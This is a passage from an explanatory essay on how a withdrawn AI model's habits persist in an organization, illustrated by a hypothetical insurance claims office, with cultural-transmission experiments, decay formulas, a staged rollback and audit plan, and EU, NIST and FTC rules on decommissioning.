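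Covert use by a minority could account for everything that looks like residual influence in the claims office. Six months after the withdrawal, the office asked for extra documents on 32 claims in 100. Suppose it would have asked on 28 had it never used the model, and that handlers who still use the model secretly ask on 45. If s is the share of claims that they handle with it, then

28 + s × (45 − 28) = 32

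which gives s = 4/17, or about 24%. If handlers secretly used the old model for about a quarter of claims and worked normally on the rest, the office would produce exactly the same figure as one in which every handler had kept a mild version of the habit. The averages can't distinguish these cases. Counts for each handler would help, but inherited habits may also be concentrated in a minority, so the office would still need to see how the same handlers decide claims in a room without phones.

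Covert use also makes the office's records less reliable. If a handler drafts a letter with AI on her phone, it is filed under her name with a date after the withdrawal. Anyone who later tries to exclude the model's output by removing letters from the two years of official use will miss this letter, and a successor model that searches the files can still find it.

Staff who miss a model may also work openly for its return, as the Finnish accountants did, or delay its replacement, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude. If the office brings back the same model, its tendency comes back too. The tendency could also return with a new model if the office chooses that model by asking handlers which candidate drafts the best letters. Handlers who no longer trust their judgment of water damage may prefer the letters most like the old ones, and so pick the candidate that asks for a plumber's report.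 This would be less likely if the office scored the candidates on claims that experienced handlers settled before the first model arrived.

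## How model-shaped practice is passed on and how it fades

Every handler who worked with the old model will eventually leave the claims office. If the habit of asking for plumber's reports exists only in their memory, it should disappear with them unless they have taught it to their replacements. This turnover takes years in an office, so researchers speed it up in the laboratory. They establish a practice in a small group, replace the members one at a time with people who don't know it, and count how many replacements it survives.

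### A planted judgment that outlasted the people who planted it

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used an optical illusion to study how a group's judgments are passed on as its members are replaced. A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move a few centimeters. Participants estimated the movement aloud after hearing greatly exaggerated figures from confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters, and they went along with those figures. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates one by one, followed by the real participants, and counted each replacement as a generation.

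Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that the exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left. It shrank gradually until the estimates were close to those of groups that had never included a confederate. Those groups correspond to N(t), the history without the model, so the experiment followed a residual influence until it had more or less disappeared.

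Generations can be converted into years only roughly. In a team of four handlers who each stay for two years, someone leaves about every six months, so four or five replacements take 24 to 30 months. If each handler stays for four years, the same number of replacements takes four to five years. These figures are rough because the participants made their next estimate within minutes, while a handler has months between departures to notice that something is wrong. On the other hand, a handler sees no evidence that a report was unnecessary, whereas the participants could at least see the light.

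Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, because each newcomer pulls it back a little in what they called "a natural direction". A belief that lasts must therefore have some value of its own. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) followed this up by planting strategies for solving a task in groups. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports that the groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one.

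A needless plumber's report has no value to the insurer or the claimant, but it may have some value to the claims handler. She can send the standard request in a few seconds, while paying on a photograph means making a judgment that someone could later blame her for. That may be enough to keep the practice going, since a practice only has to suit the people who carry it out.

A practice can also change as people pass it on. Mesoudi and Whiten describe experiments from the 1930s in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had a text passed along a chain of people, each recalling it for the next. The texts lost detail until only the gist was left, and people altered what remained to fit what they already knew. In the same way, "Leak over $150: get a plumber's report" might become "Leaks need a report" after a few handovers. The newest handlers would then be stricter than the model was, and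 an investigator looking for a jump in requests at $150 would not find one.

### Why membership in an organization matters

In 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the moving-light experiment and told participants that they belonged to an organization. They passed on the exaggerated estimates significantly more faithfully, although the light was the same and the estimates were just as wrong.

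Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that this may reflect an instinct for loyalty to one's own group. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, instead explains that people treat a practice attached to a formal position as a fact about the job, whoever holds it, so newcomers accept it without needing a reason. In an office, the loyalty explanation predicts that temporary agency staff will be slow to pick up the habit of asking for reports, while Zucker's predicts that they will pick it up as soon as they see it on the checklist.

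Zucker lists three things that entrench a routine: how explicitly the organization has written it down, how long it has existed, and how many other tasks depend on it. The $150 rule has all three kinds of support, because it is on the checklist, it is no longer new, and two clerks are employed to chase the reports. The model's phrase "Thank you for reaching out" is only a habit, and Zucker expects people to change simple habits easily once they know a better way. By this reasoning, the model's style should fade sooner than its rules, although her review is mainly theoretical on this point and doesn't measure how long either lasts.

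She also argues that punishment weakens an entrenched practice, because a threat implies that people have an attractive alternative. If a manager disciplines handlers who skip the plumber's report, other handlers may start to wonder whether they need the report.

### A strategy that outlived the machine that found it

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) used a machine to introduce a good strategy, whereas the experiments with the light introduced an error.

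Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points, and a player made ten moves. A cautious player could collect 200 points on every move, for a total of 2,000. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach the part of the network where every link paid 400:

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

People dislike losses, so they rarely found this strategy. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human groups discovered it. A small learning program, which trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, found it reliably.

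The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, then played four new networks for the next generation to watch. Players knew that a demonstrator might be a machine, but not which ones were.

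In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, some players in every later generation used the winning strategy. In the other six, the first human learners picked it up, but it then died out. Across all 15 populations, about 30–50% of the players in each generation after the first described the strategy when asked to write down how they played. The share was presumably higher in the populations that kept the strategy. Later players never saw these descriptions, so each generation had to work the strategy out from the moves.

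The machines' effect on scores seems to have weakened over time. People who learned directly from the first generation scored about 405 points more than people at the same stage in the all-human populations. Three generations later, the advantage was 229 points. Both figures are uncertain. One all-human population also discovered the strategy late in the experiment, which would have narrowed the gap even if the machines' influence had not faded.

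Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change human practice permanently. The discovery must be hard enough that people would not find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot versions of the game, people found the simplest strategies without a machine and could not learn those that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. In an earlier experiment by Brinkmann and others, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), which used a related network task, the algorithm's solutions did not last. The range of difficulty in which a discovery survives may therefore be fairly narrow.

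Success was also easy to see in the 2026 game because scores were displayed, and 86.7% of players chose to learn from the highest scorer available. Even so, six of the 15 populations lost a strategy that would have earned them more money. With eight people in a generation, a useful practice can disappear by chance, for instance if the few who understand it make mistakes in the rounds that others watch. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger populations to be better protected against such losses.

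A claims office might have its own version of the winning strategy. Suppose the old model advised handlers to phone a claimant before writing, which takes ten minutes and usually saves three letters. Few handlers would have tried this themselves, because the call takes time before it saves any. If the office publishes how quickly each handler settles claims, newcomers will see that those who phone are faster and will copy them. This would be residual influence that nobody would want to remove.

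The request for a plumber's report is easy to learn, but any cautious person could have thought of it, and it has no visible advantage. Under the conditions that Brinkmann and colleagues propose, it should not last. But experiments in which people can't easily see what works suggest that it might.

### When nobody can tell whether a practice works

Caldwell and Eve asked people to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modeling clay. Each builder first saw photographs of the two previous towers. At the start of each chain of five people, the photographs showed towers made by the experimenter, either in a boxy "cubic" design or as a tripod. From the third builder on, participants saw only towers made by other participants. Participants earned £1 plus 50 pence for every 10 centimeters of height.

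Half of the chains got only this information. In the other half, builders also heard that their tower would go through five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it, and that they would lose money if it collapsed. The tests were fictional. The experimenter sat next to the tower for five minutes without touching it, so the two conditions differed only in how well people thought they could predict their pay.

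Uncertain builders copied more. Caldwell and Eve scored each tower on four features of the planted design. Among the last three builders in each chain, the average score in the uncertain condition was 2.5 for the cubic design and 1.9 for the tripod. In the other condition, the averages were 1.1 and 1.4, respectively, no closer to the planted design than chance.

Caldwell and Eve describe this as slower cultural change, but most of the difference was there from the beginning. The first two builders, who had seen at least one planted tower, copied more closely when they were uncertain. After that, resemblance to the planted design fell by similar amounts in both conditions, and the small difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty makes people copy more, but it is weaker evidence that uncertainty slows the fading once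 it has begun. The analysis covers only 18 chains, because the researchers left out two in which participants probably hadn't believed in the tests.

People copied the worse design about as faithfully as the better one, and it cost them money. The last three builders in chains that began with the cubic design averaged 37 and 43 centimeters in the two conditions, compared with 49 and 57 in chains that began with the tripod.

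In a computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, by contrast, good strategies failed to last when rewards were noisy. The two results are compatible because the planted practice was more common at the start of the tower chains, where the first builder saw only the planted design. In the simulation, only five of the 20 agents in the first generation were machines, and noise made it hard for learners to tell whom to copy. Weak feedback seems to protect a practice that everyone already uses, and to stop a better one from spreading if only a few people use it.

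After two years with the model, the claims office is more like the tower chains. A new handler who opens ten old files on leaks will find a plumber's report in most of them. She never learns what would have happened without the report, so copying the old files is the safe choice. A colleague who pays small claims on the basis of photographs may be doing better work, but the office publishes no scores that would show it.

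Whether a practice lasts also depends on how newcomers learn it. In an experiment by Schotter and Sopher that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, successive pairs of players earned money only if both chose the same one of two options, and each player preferred a different option. Some pairs could see what all earlier pairs had chosen and earned. Others got advice from the previous pair. With advice, players settled into conventions that lasted for long periods, but with only the record of past choices, they kept switching. If offices are similar, a mentor who tells a new claims handler to "always get the plumber's report" will do more to preserve the practice than thousands of old letters. The comparison is loose, because the players needed a convention to earn anything, while claims handlers can each work in their own way.

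Advice can also improve a practice. Baum and colleagues had groups choose between anagrams with small, immediate payoffs and anagrams with larger, delayed ones, and replaced the members over time. The groups gradually settled on the better choice because existing members steered newcomers toward it, even though some of what they said about the payoffs was wrong. Groups can evidently keep a good habit while explaining it incorrectly, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't keep a bad one in the same way.

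### How fast a stock of knowledge shrinks

Laboratory generations leave out the calendar. Researchers who study manufacturing have approached forgetting from the other direction, by asking how much of what an organization has learned is still there a month later. They treat knowledge as a stock that grows with experience and wears away over time:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and q(t) is the knowledge the organization adds that month, which researchers usually measure by output. λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing. If λ is 0.9, a tenth of the stock disappears every month and new experience has to replace it.

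When the experience stops, q(t) is zero and the stock after t months is λ to the power t, multiplied by the starting amount. Small differences in λ then matter a great deal, as these values, chosen for illustration, show:

| Share kept each month (λ) | Half is gone after | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 months | 3% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 months | 28% |
| 0.96 | 17 months | 61% |

Researchers have estimated λ for shipyards, pizza franchises and aircraft production, and they dispute how fast knowledge depreciates. The rate is hard to estimate partly because nobody can observe the stock of knowledge directly. When a shipyard needs more hours of labor per ship than expected from its past output, a researcher infers that the yard has lost knowledge. But the yard might have changed the design or lost its best supplier, and a calculation that ignores this will count the extra hours as forgetting.

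Applying these estimates to a rollback raises a further problem, because they concern the skill of making something efficiently, and a model's tendency is not a skill. An office could forget how to settle claims quickly and still keep asking for plumber's reports. The equation is useful mainly for separating two easily confused questions: how quickly the old influence wears away, and whether anything is still adding to it. q(t) should be zero after a rollback, but it won't be if handlers secretly use the old model on their phones or if a successor model learns from the old model's letters.

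The decay rate λ may also not be constant. In Corbett and Tangen's two-month experiment on popular misconceptions, the effect of talking to a corrective AI shrank by about 47% a month in the first ten days and about 19% a month after that. If inherited habits fade in the same way, an office that extrapolates from their decline in the first few weeks will expect them to disappear too soon.

### Templates that multiply

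Written carriers don't fade as memories do. A template stays exactly as it was until someone retires it, and people can copy it. Suppose that the claims office has 200 letter templates based on the old model's drafts when it withdraws the model. Each month staff retire a share r of the templates in use and make copies of a share c. After t months the number left is

S(t) = 200 × (1 − r + c)^t

Even a fairly low rate of copying can make templates last much longer. If staff retire 4% of their templates each month and copy none, the number of templates halves in about 17 months. If they also copy 3% each month, the number falls by only 1% a month and takes about 69 months to halve, roughly four times as long.

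The stock of templates shrinks only if staff retire them faster than they copy them, and it grows if they copy faster. An office that retires 10% of its templates a month and copies 10% looks much busier than one that does neither, but its stock shrinks no faster.

Copying also hides where the templates came from. After 69 months the office has 100 templates left, but only about 12 are from the original 200 (200 × 0.96^69 ≈ 12). Staff made the other 88 after the withdrawal, as copies or copies of copies. An auditor who searched for files from the two years of the model's use would find about 12 and might reasonably report that the problem was nearly over.

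The formula assumes that people treat all templates alike, which they seldom do. Suppose 20 of the 200 are short and handy, and each month staff copy 6% of these and retire 2%. The other 180 are clumsy, so nobody copies them, and staff retire 4% a month. The total falls from 200 to about 117 after 28 months, then rises to about 157 after four years, of which about 131 descend from the 20 handy templates.

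The templates that survive will be the ones people find easiest to use, as Weick and Gilfillan found for strategies. "Please send a plumber's report" is short and fits almost any leak, so it would probably survive.

### Who leaves and who stays

The experiments suggest that habits should last longest where turnover is low, because each newcomer in Jacobs and Campbell's groups weakened the exaggeration a little. In an office whose handlers stay for ten years, very few newcomers arrive to weaken a habit.

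Turnover can also strengthen the practice, depending on who leaves. Suppose 30 of the office's 40 handlers worked there before the model arrived and remember paying small claims on photographs. The other ten learned the job with the model and have never done it any other way. If the longer-serving handlers retire first, the office loses the only people who know from experience that it can manage without the reports. Newcomers in the light experiment could correct the group because they could see the light for themselves, but a new claims handler has no such independent evidence. If the written rule is still on the checklist, a complete change of staff may leave it stronger than before.

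People often conform, meaning that they adopt the most common practice more readily than its share alone would explain. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten review, about 70% of the participants who could see others' choices did this, and about 30% ignored what others were doing. Newcomers who conform will ask for the report while most handlers do, and will stop asking once most handlers have stopped. A habit could therefore hold steady for a long time after a rollback and then disappear fairly quickly, and an office that measured it only once, during the steady period, would have no warning.

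Practices spread between organizations by a similar process. Zucker cites her study with Pamela Tolbert of civil service reform in American cities. A city's size and the share of its residents born abroad helped predict whether it would adopt the reform between 1885 and 1914, but not between 1915 and 1934. The usual justification also changed, from fighting corruption to the idea that any modern, efficient government would have such a system. Later cities seem to have adopted the reform largely because it had become normal. A rival insurer could adopt the $150 rule for the same reason, without ever having used the model.

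This kind of spread makes residual influence harder to measure. Suppose an insurer gave the model to twenty branches and not to the other twenty, and six months after the withdrawal the first group asks for extra documents on 32 claims in 100. The second group would ask on 28 if the branches had no contact, but some handlers have transferred there from the first group and brought their templates, so it asks on 30. Comparing the two groups gives a residual influence of 2 claims in 100, when the true figure is 4. To avoid this underestimate, the insurer would have to compare branches that share neither staff nor a template folder.

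## What a fuller rollback would involve

Restoring an old version of a program doesn't undo what the newer version did. Suppose an online shop installs a faulty update that charges 300 customers twice. Going back to the previous version prevents more double charges, but the wrong ones are still in the database, and the old program treats them as ordinary payments. The engineers could restore the database from a backup, but they would lose every genuine order placed since the backup. Instead, they usually write a compensating action, which in this case refunds each second charge.

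Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) set out this idea in *Sagas*, a paper on long-running database tasks. They divided each task into steps and paired each step with a compensating one that could undo its effect later. Compensation need not return the database to its exact earlier state, because other programs may have used the data in the meantime. Similarly, the claims office can't unsend a letter asking for a plumber's report, but it can reimburse the claimant for the $90 the report cost.

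The office has a harder job than the shop, whose database lists every double charge. The office has no list of the handlers whose judgment the model changed, so it has to look for the model's influence and then check whether the repairs worked.

### A sequence for the claims office

The managers should save the evidence before they switch the model off. They need its drafts and scores, the prompts and settings behind them, and a list of the claims it handled. They should also run the model one last time on a few hundred old claims, because they may not get another chance. The results would show which kinds of claim it over-asked on, and an investigator could later compare them with what handlers do on their own. The managers can then close the accounts and test the handlers. They need a measurement from before the repairs to tell later how much has changed.

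Next, staff list the prompts, templates, rules and records still in use and note where each came from. Dates settle some cases, since a template older than the model can't have come from it. Software can check the rest for sentences shared with the model's saved drafts. Somebody may have to ask the manager who wrote the $150 rule where it came from. The origin of some items will remain unknown.

The office can't review everything at once, so it should start with whatever does the most harm. A rough measure multiplies how often staff use an item by how often it leads to a needless request and by what each request costs the claimant. An experienced handler could estimate the second of these from a sample of files. At $90 for each plumber's report, the list might begin like this:

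| Item | Uses a month | Needless requests per 100 uses | Monthly cost to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $150 rule | 100 | 30 | $2,700 |
| "Leak, standard reply" template | 60 | 40 | $2,160 |
| INCOMPLETE marks on old files | 60 | 5 | $270 |
| "Thank you for reaching out" | 900 | 0 | $0 |

Adding up the last column would exaggerate the harm, because the rule and the template often produce the same request. Removing only one of them may achieve very little, so the office should delete the rule from the checklist and the required field from the software, rewrite the template, and move the old letters to an archive that neither handlers nor the new model search. It would also have to change the target of 90% complete files and give the two clerks other work, or handlers would still have good reasons to ask for the reports.

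Handlers should review past decisions after these repairs, because under the old rule they would probably decide them the same way again. Suppose 600 claimants never answered a request for documents and received nothing. Their files come first, since they lost a whole payment, while claimants who bought a report lost $90. Handlers can pay wherever the photographs already on file are enough, and they should go through all 600 files without waiting for complaints. Johnson and colleagues report that Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over an algorithm that cut their home care, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got no compensation.

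Retraining should concentrate on the claims the model got wrong. If it behaved as though the limit for a plumber's report were $150 instead of $500, handlers need practice on leak claims between those amounts. They would decide each claim alone and then learn what an experienced colleague would have done. Some of the practice claims should be ones that do need a report. Otherwise handlers may simply become more willing to pay, much as feedback may have made medical students more inclined to answer "positive".

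### Whether undoing a practice works

No published study seems to have tested such a sequence after an AI model was withdrawn. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, psychology and scientific publishing, where people have tried to remove established practices and false information.

In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer surgical patients in intensive care died if doctors kept their blood sugar within a tight, low range. In 2009, a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that tight control increased deaths. Niven and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, followed 113 American units through both events. Tight control slowly became more common after the first trial but declined little or not at all after the second. The study relied on patients' blood sugar readings, so it can't show what their doctors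 intended. Still, it suggests that announcing that a practice is harmful may not end it.

More active measures can work. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians in 47 practices. In one group, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an infection it wouldn't help had to type a justification in the patient's record. Another group received regular emails comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest needless antibiotics. Needless prescribing fell even in the control group, but it fell by about 7 percentage points more with the justifications and 5 points more with the emails. A year after the measures ended, the emails still seemed to make a difference, but the justifications did not.

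The claims office could both require a typed reason for every plumber's report and show handlers how their request rates compare with those of colleagues who ask least often. It should expect to lose some of the improvement when it ends these measures, and it would have to check that handlers don't start skipping reports they need.

Psychologists have found that people go on using information after they learn that it is false, which they call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another cause. Reading about a fire is very different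 from handling claims, but the result suggests that retraining should offer a replacement rule. "Pay leaks under $500 on a photograph that shows the damage" will probably work better than "Stop asking for plumber's reports".

Scientific journals retract seriously flawed papers by publishing a notice, which many authors miss or ignore. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical papers cited an article after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. Some authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, but that is unlikely to explain most of the other passages. The office would have a similar problem if it marked the leak template "withdrawn" in the shared folder. A handler who had saved her own copy last year would never see the mark, so someone has to look for saved copies.

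### Testing what remains

The most direct test is to mix old claims with known right answers into handlers' normal work under invented names. The office should tell handlers that some claims will be tests, without revealing which. Because everyone gets the same test claims, differences in the results can't be due to a storm or a wave of fraud.

The hidden claims should include small leaks that the model got wrong, difficult claims of other kinds, and claims that do need a report. Comparing the small leaks with the other difficult claims helps distinguish an inherited tendency from lost confidence. If handlers don't ask for a report when a claim needs one, the retraining has gone too far.

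Hidden claims alone can't show whether a habit began with the model, so the insurer should give the same test to handlers at branches that never used it, to check whether the company would have had the habit anyway. If every branch used the model, the insurer could look at claims the model never handled, such as theft. This is a weaker comparison, because a handler who learned to demand paperwork for leaks may demand it for thefts too.

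An insurer with forty branches could withdraw the model everywhere on the same day, then repair the rules and templates in ten branches at a time, in random order, at three-month intervals. If needless requests fall in each group shortly after its repairs, the repairs are the likely cause, since an outside event that coincided with one round could not explain a similar drop after all four. If requests fall everywhere at once, the habit may be fading without help, and the insurer can save the cost of the remaining repairs. Staggering the withdrawal instead would allow a similar comparison, but the last ten branches would use a faulty model for nine more months, which is hard to defend if it is harming claimants.

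The insurer should decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it considers a residual influence below 2 requests in 100 negligible. It compares n claims from branches that used the model with n from branches that never did, and a share p of claims leads to a request. The margin of error for the difference is then roughly

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.28 and 2,000 claims in each group, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. Even if the two groups had identical rates, the insurer could not rule out a residual influence above 2 percentage points. To do so, it would need about 3,900 claims in each group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same handler resemble each other.

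Hidden claims require fewer answers because they target the cases where the influence should be largest. If handlers who never used the model ask for reports on 10% of the small leaks, and the insurer treats a difference of 5 points as negligible, about 280 answers in each group could be enough. Again, this figure does not allow for handlers who answer many times.

The insurer could schedule tests at three, six and twelve months and stop after two passes in a row. Testing every month and stopping at the first good result would be a mistake, since enough tests will produce a good result by luck. If the branches still fail after a year, the insurer should continue only if another round of repairs would cost less than the remaining harm. One more check after three or four years would be sensible, because the surviving templates may have multiplied by then.

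### Frimpong's decommissioning protocol

Frimpong's protocol has 13 steps, numbered from 0 to 12, each with documents that an auditor could ask to see.

| Step | Task | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Define what triggers a withdrawal | Signed authorization |
| 1 | Freeze the record of decisions | Archived outputs, decision logs |
| 2 | Document the system's purpose and actual use | Intended-use statement, list of user roles |
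| 3 | Review incidents and near misses | Incident register, summary of causes |
| 4 | Audit records for contamination | Report tracing where data came from |
| 5 | Assess surviving workflows | Written procedures from before and after |
| 6 | Assess lost judgment | Operator interviews, review of decision quality |
| 7 | Assess lost trust and unfair effects | Complaints, inclusion audit |
| 8 | Provide for appeals and redress | Appeals channel, closure report |
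| 9 | Assign responsibility for remaining risk | Named responsible officer |
| 10 | Make corrections | Revised procedures, retraining records |
| 11 | Repair legitimacy and inform the public | Public notice, briefings |
| 12 | Archive the lessons | After-action review, new procurement clauses |

The protocol covers responsibility, appeals and public communication more thoroughly than the claims office's sequence does, but it is weaker on checking results. Retraining records and revised procedures show that an organization acted, but they don't show that its staff now decide differently. The protocol also has no comparison group, and interviews won't reveal a change in judgment that handlers haven't noticed. It doesn't mention prompts by name, though an auditor could reasonably count them as part of a workflow.

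Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol and doubts that many organizations would adopt it voluntarily, particularly because Step 9 would require them to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. Frimpong therefore suggests that regulators or large buyers make the protocol a condition of a license or contract, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation. Without that protection, the organizations that adopt it may be those with the least damaging evidence to report.

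A government could test the protocol fairly easily by requiring it of a randomly chosen half of the agencies about to retire an AI system. A year later, it could give hidden test cases to staff in both halves.

### What laws and standards require

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "withdrawal" narrowly, as keeping a system in the supply chain off the market. A recall returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it, and the claims office's rollback is closer to that. *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, to inform the organizations that use it.

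These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set them to start on December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even then, they probably wouldn't apply to a model that drafts letters about leaks, because the list's insurance entry concerns pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance.

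The EU AI Act's *Article 79* has applied since August 2, 2026. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and a national authority finds that it also breaks the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. An office could switch off a model in that time but could hardly review two years of templates. None of these articles mentions the prompts, rules or habits of the organization that used the system. A prompt built into the vendor's product would presumably disappear with the product, while prompts that handlers wrote themselves would stay. The 2026 amendment does help preserve evidence by allowing the EU's AI Office to order operators of the systems it supervises to keep data and documents needed to assess compliance.

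The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. GOVERN 1.7, a provision in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls for procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". In its companion Playbook, NIST suggests that these procedures cover the systems that depend on the AI, legal duties to keep data, and the move to any replacement. The script that sorts claims by the words COMPLETE and INCOMPLETE would count as a dependent system, and a prompt might too, on a loose reading. A related provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, covers switching off models or components that don't perform as intended.

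Neither provision mentions decision rules or staff habits, but the Playbook's reading list includes *The Algorithmic Imprint*, a paper on how an algorithm's effects outlast its use. Whoever compiled the list was therefore familiar with the idea. NIST is revising the framework and could add the idea to the recommended actions.

Australian government agencies have a firmer duty under *Statement 40* of their AI standard, which requires a decommissioning plan that identifies the components they will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose. They must also analyze the effects on their operations and notify employees, partners and users. A careful agency could list its old prompts among the reused components, but the statement does not mention prompts.

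The broadest wording comes from US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases about misused personal data. In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from Facebook users, along with "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that data (Locke Lord, 2024). Read literally, "work product" could include a written rule derived from a model trained on the data, though the FTC is not known to have applied the wording that way.

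Later orders were usually more specific. The photo app company Everalbum had 90 days to delete "models or algorithms" developed with illegally collected data, and it confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so, according to another law firm, Mintz (2024). In December 2023 the FTC announced an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and "any algorithms or other products" developed from them. Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete theirs, a useful requirement for any rollback because copies often end up outside the organization. But these orders were a remedy for misusing data, and the FTC would have no such reason to act against a lawfully trained model whose outputs call for too much paperwork.

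The FTC may also be giving up deletion orders. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. The AI company Clarifai had trained facial recognition models on OkCupid photos, and it deleted the models and 3 million photos anyway, according to Reuters (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

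Deleting a model can also destroy evidence. An office that had to delete its old model could no longer run it on test claims and compare the results with what handlers do. NIST similarly warns against indiscriminate deletion because investigators may need the system later.

### Cost, missing records and practices worth keeping

A full review of 200 templates would cost the office $5,000 if each took half an hour at $50 an hour. That seems reasonable if it prevents needless requests that cost claimants $2,700 a month. But the insurer pays for the review while claimants get most of the benefit, so managers who count only the company's costs may never start it. Reviewing the ten most used templates first would cost $250 and probably prevent much of the harm.

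Forcing an organization to make repairs can cost far more. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers who secured the settlement over Idaho's home care algorithm spent more than $40,000 on expert advice and 2,000 hours of their own time. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organizations limit how many other processes depend on an algorithm and budget for a backup plan in case they have to stop using it.

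The office can judge a template or rule by its results, even without a record of where it came from. If a sample of files shows that the $150 rule rarely changes what the insurer pays, the rule is probably wasteful, whether it came from a model or from a cautious manager twenty years ago. The office does need to know the origin to measure the model's residual influence. For new templates and rules, it should record the date, the reason and any model involved.

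The same approach protects useful practices. If phoning claimants before writing to them saves letters, the office should keep doing it, even though the old model suggested it. Handlers who have phoned for two years may overrate the practice because it is familiar, so the office could have half of them stop for a month and compare the results. It should suspend the $150 rule in only a few branches at first, in case the reports have been catching false claims. If it keeps a practice, it should write down why, so that new handlers can question the reason if circumstances change.

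### A model used for days and a model used for years

If the office had used a faulty model only from a Thursday to the following Monday, the cleanup might take just an afternoon. Staff would recheck the claims the model handled and review any templates, code and agent notes saved on those days. Managers would also tell handlers what the model got wrong. In experiments, people adopted an AI's error in about 15 minutes, so a short message is worth sending even after only a few days of use. Retraining everyone or setting up comparison branches would probably cost more than it saved.

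High stakes can justify a fuller rollback. A hospital whose model suggested wrong drug doses for four days should recheck every dose it influenced, while a company that used a model to suggest meeting room names for the same period doesn't need to review them.

After using the model for two years, the claims office would need something close to the full sequence. In the first week it would save the model's records, run the last tests and close the accounts. Over the next month or two it would change the required field, the checklist and the most used templates. Then it would reopen the abandoned claims and retrain handlers on small leaks, with hidden tests at three, six and twelve months. If it can do only part of this, it should save the records first, because it can't recreate deleted logs but can still rewrite a bad template next year.
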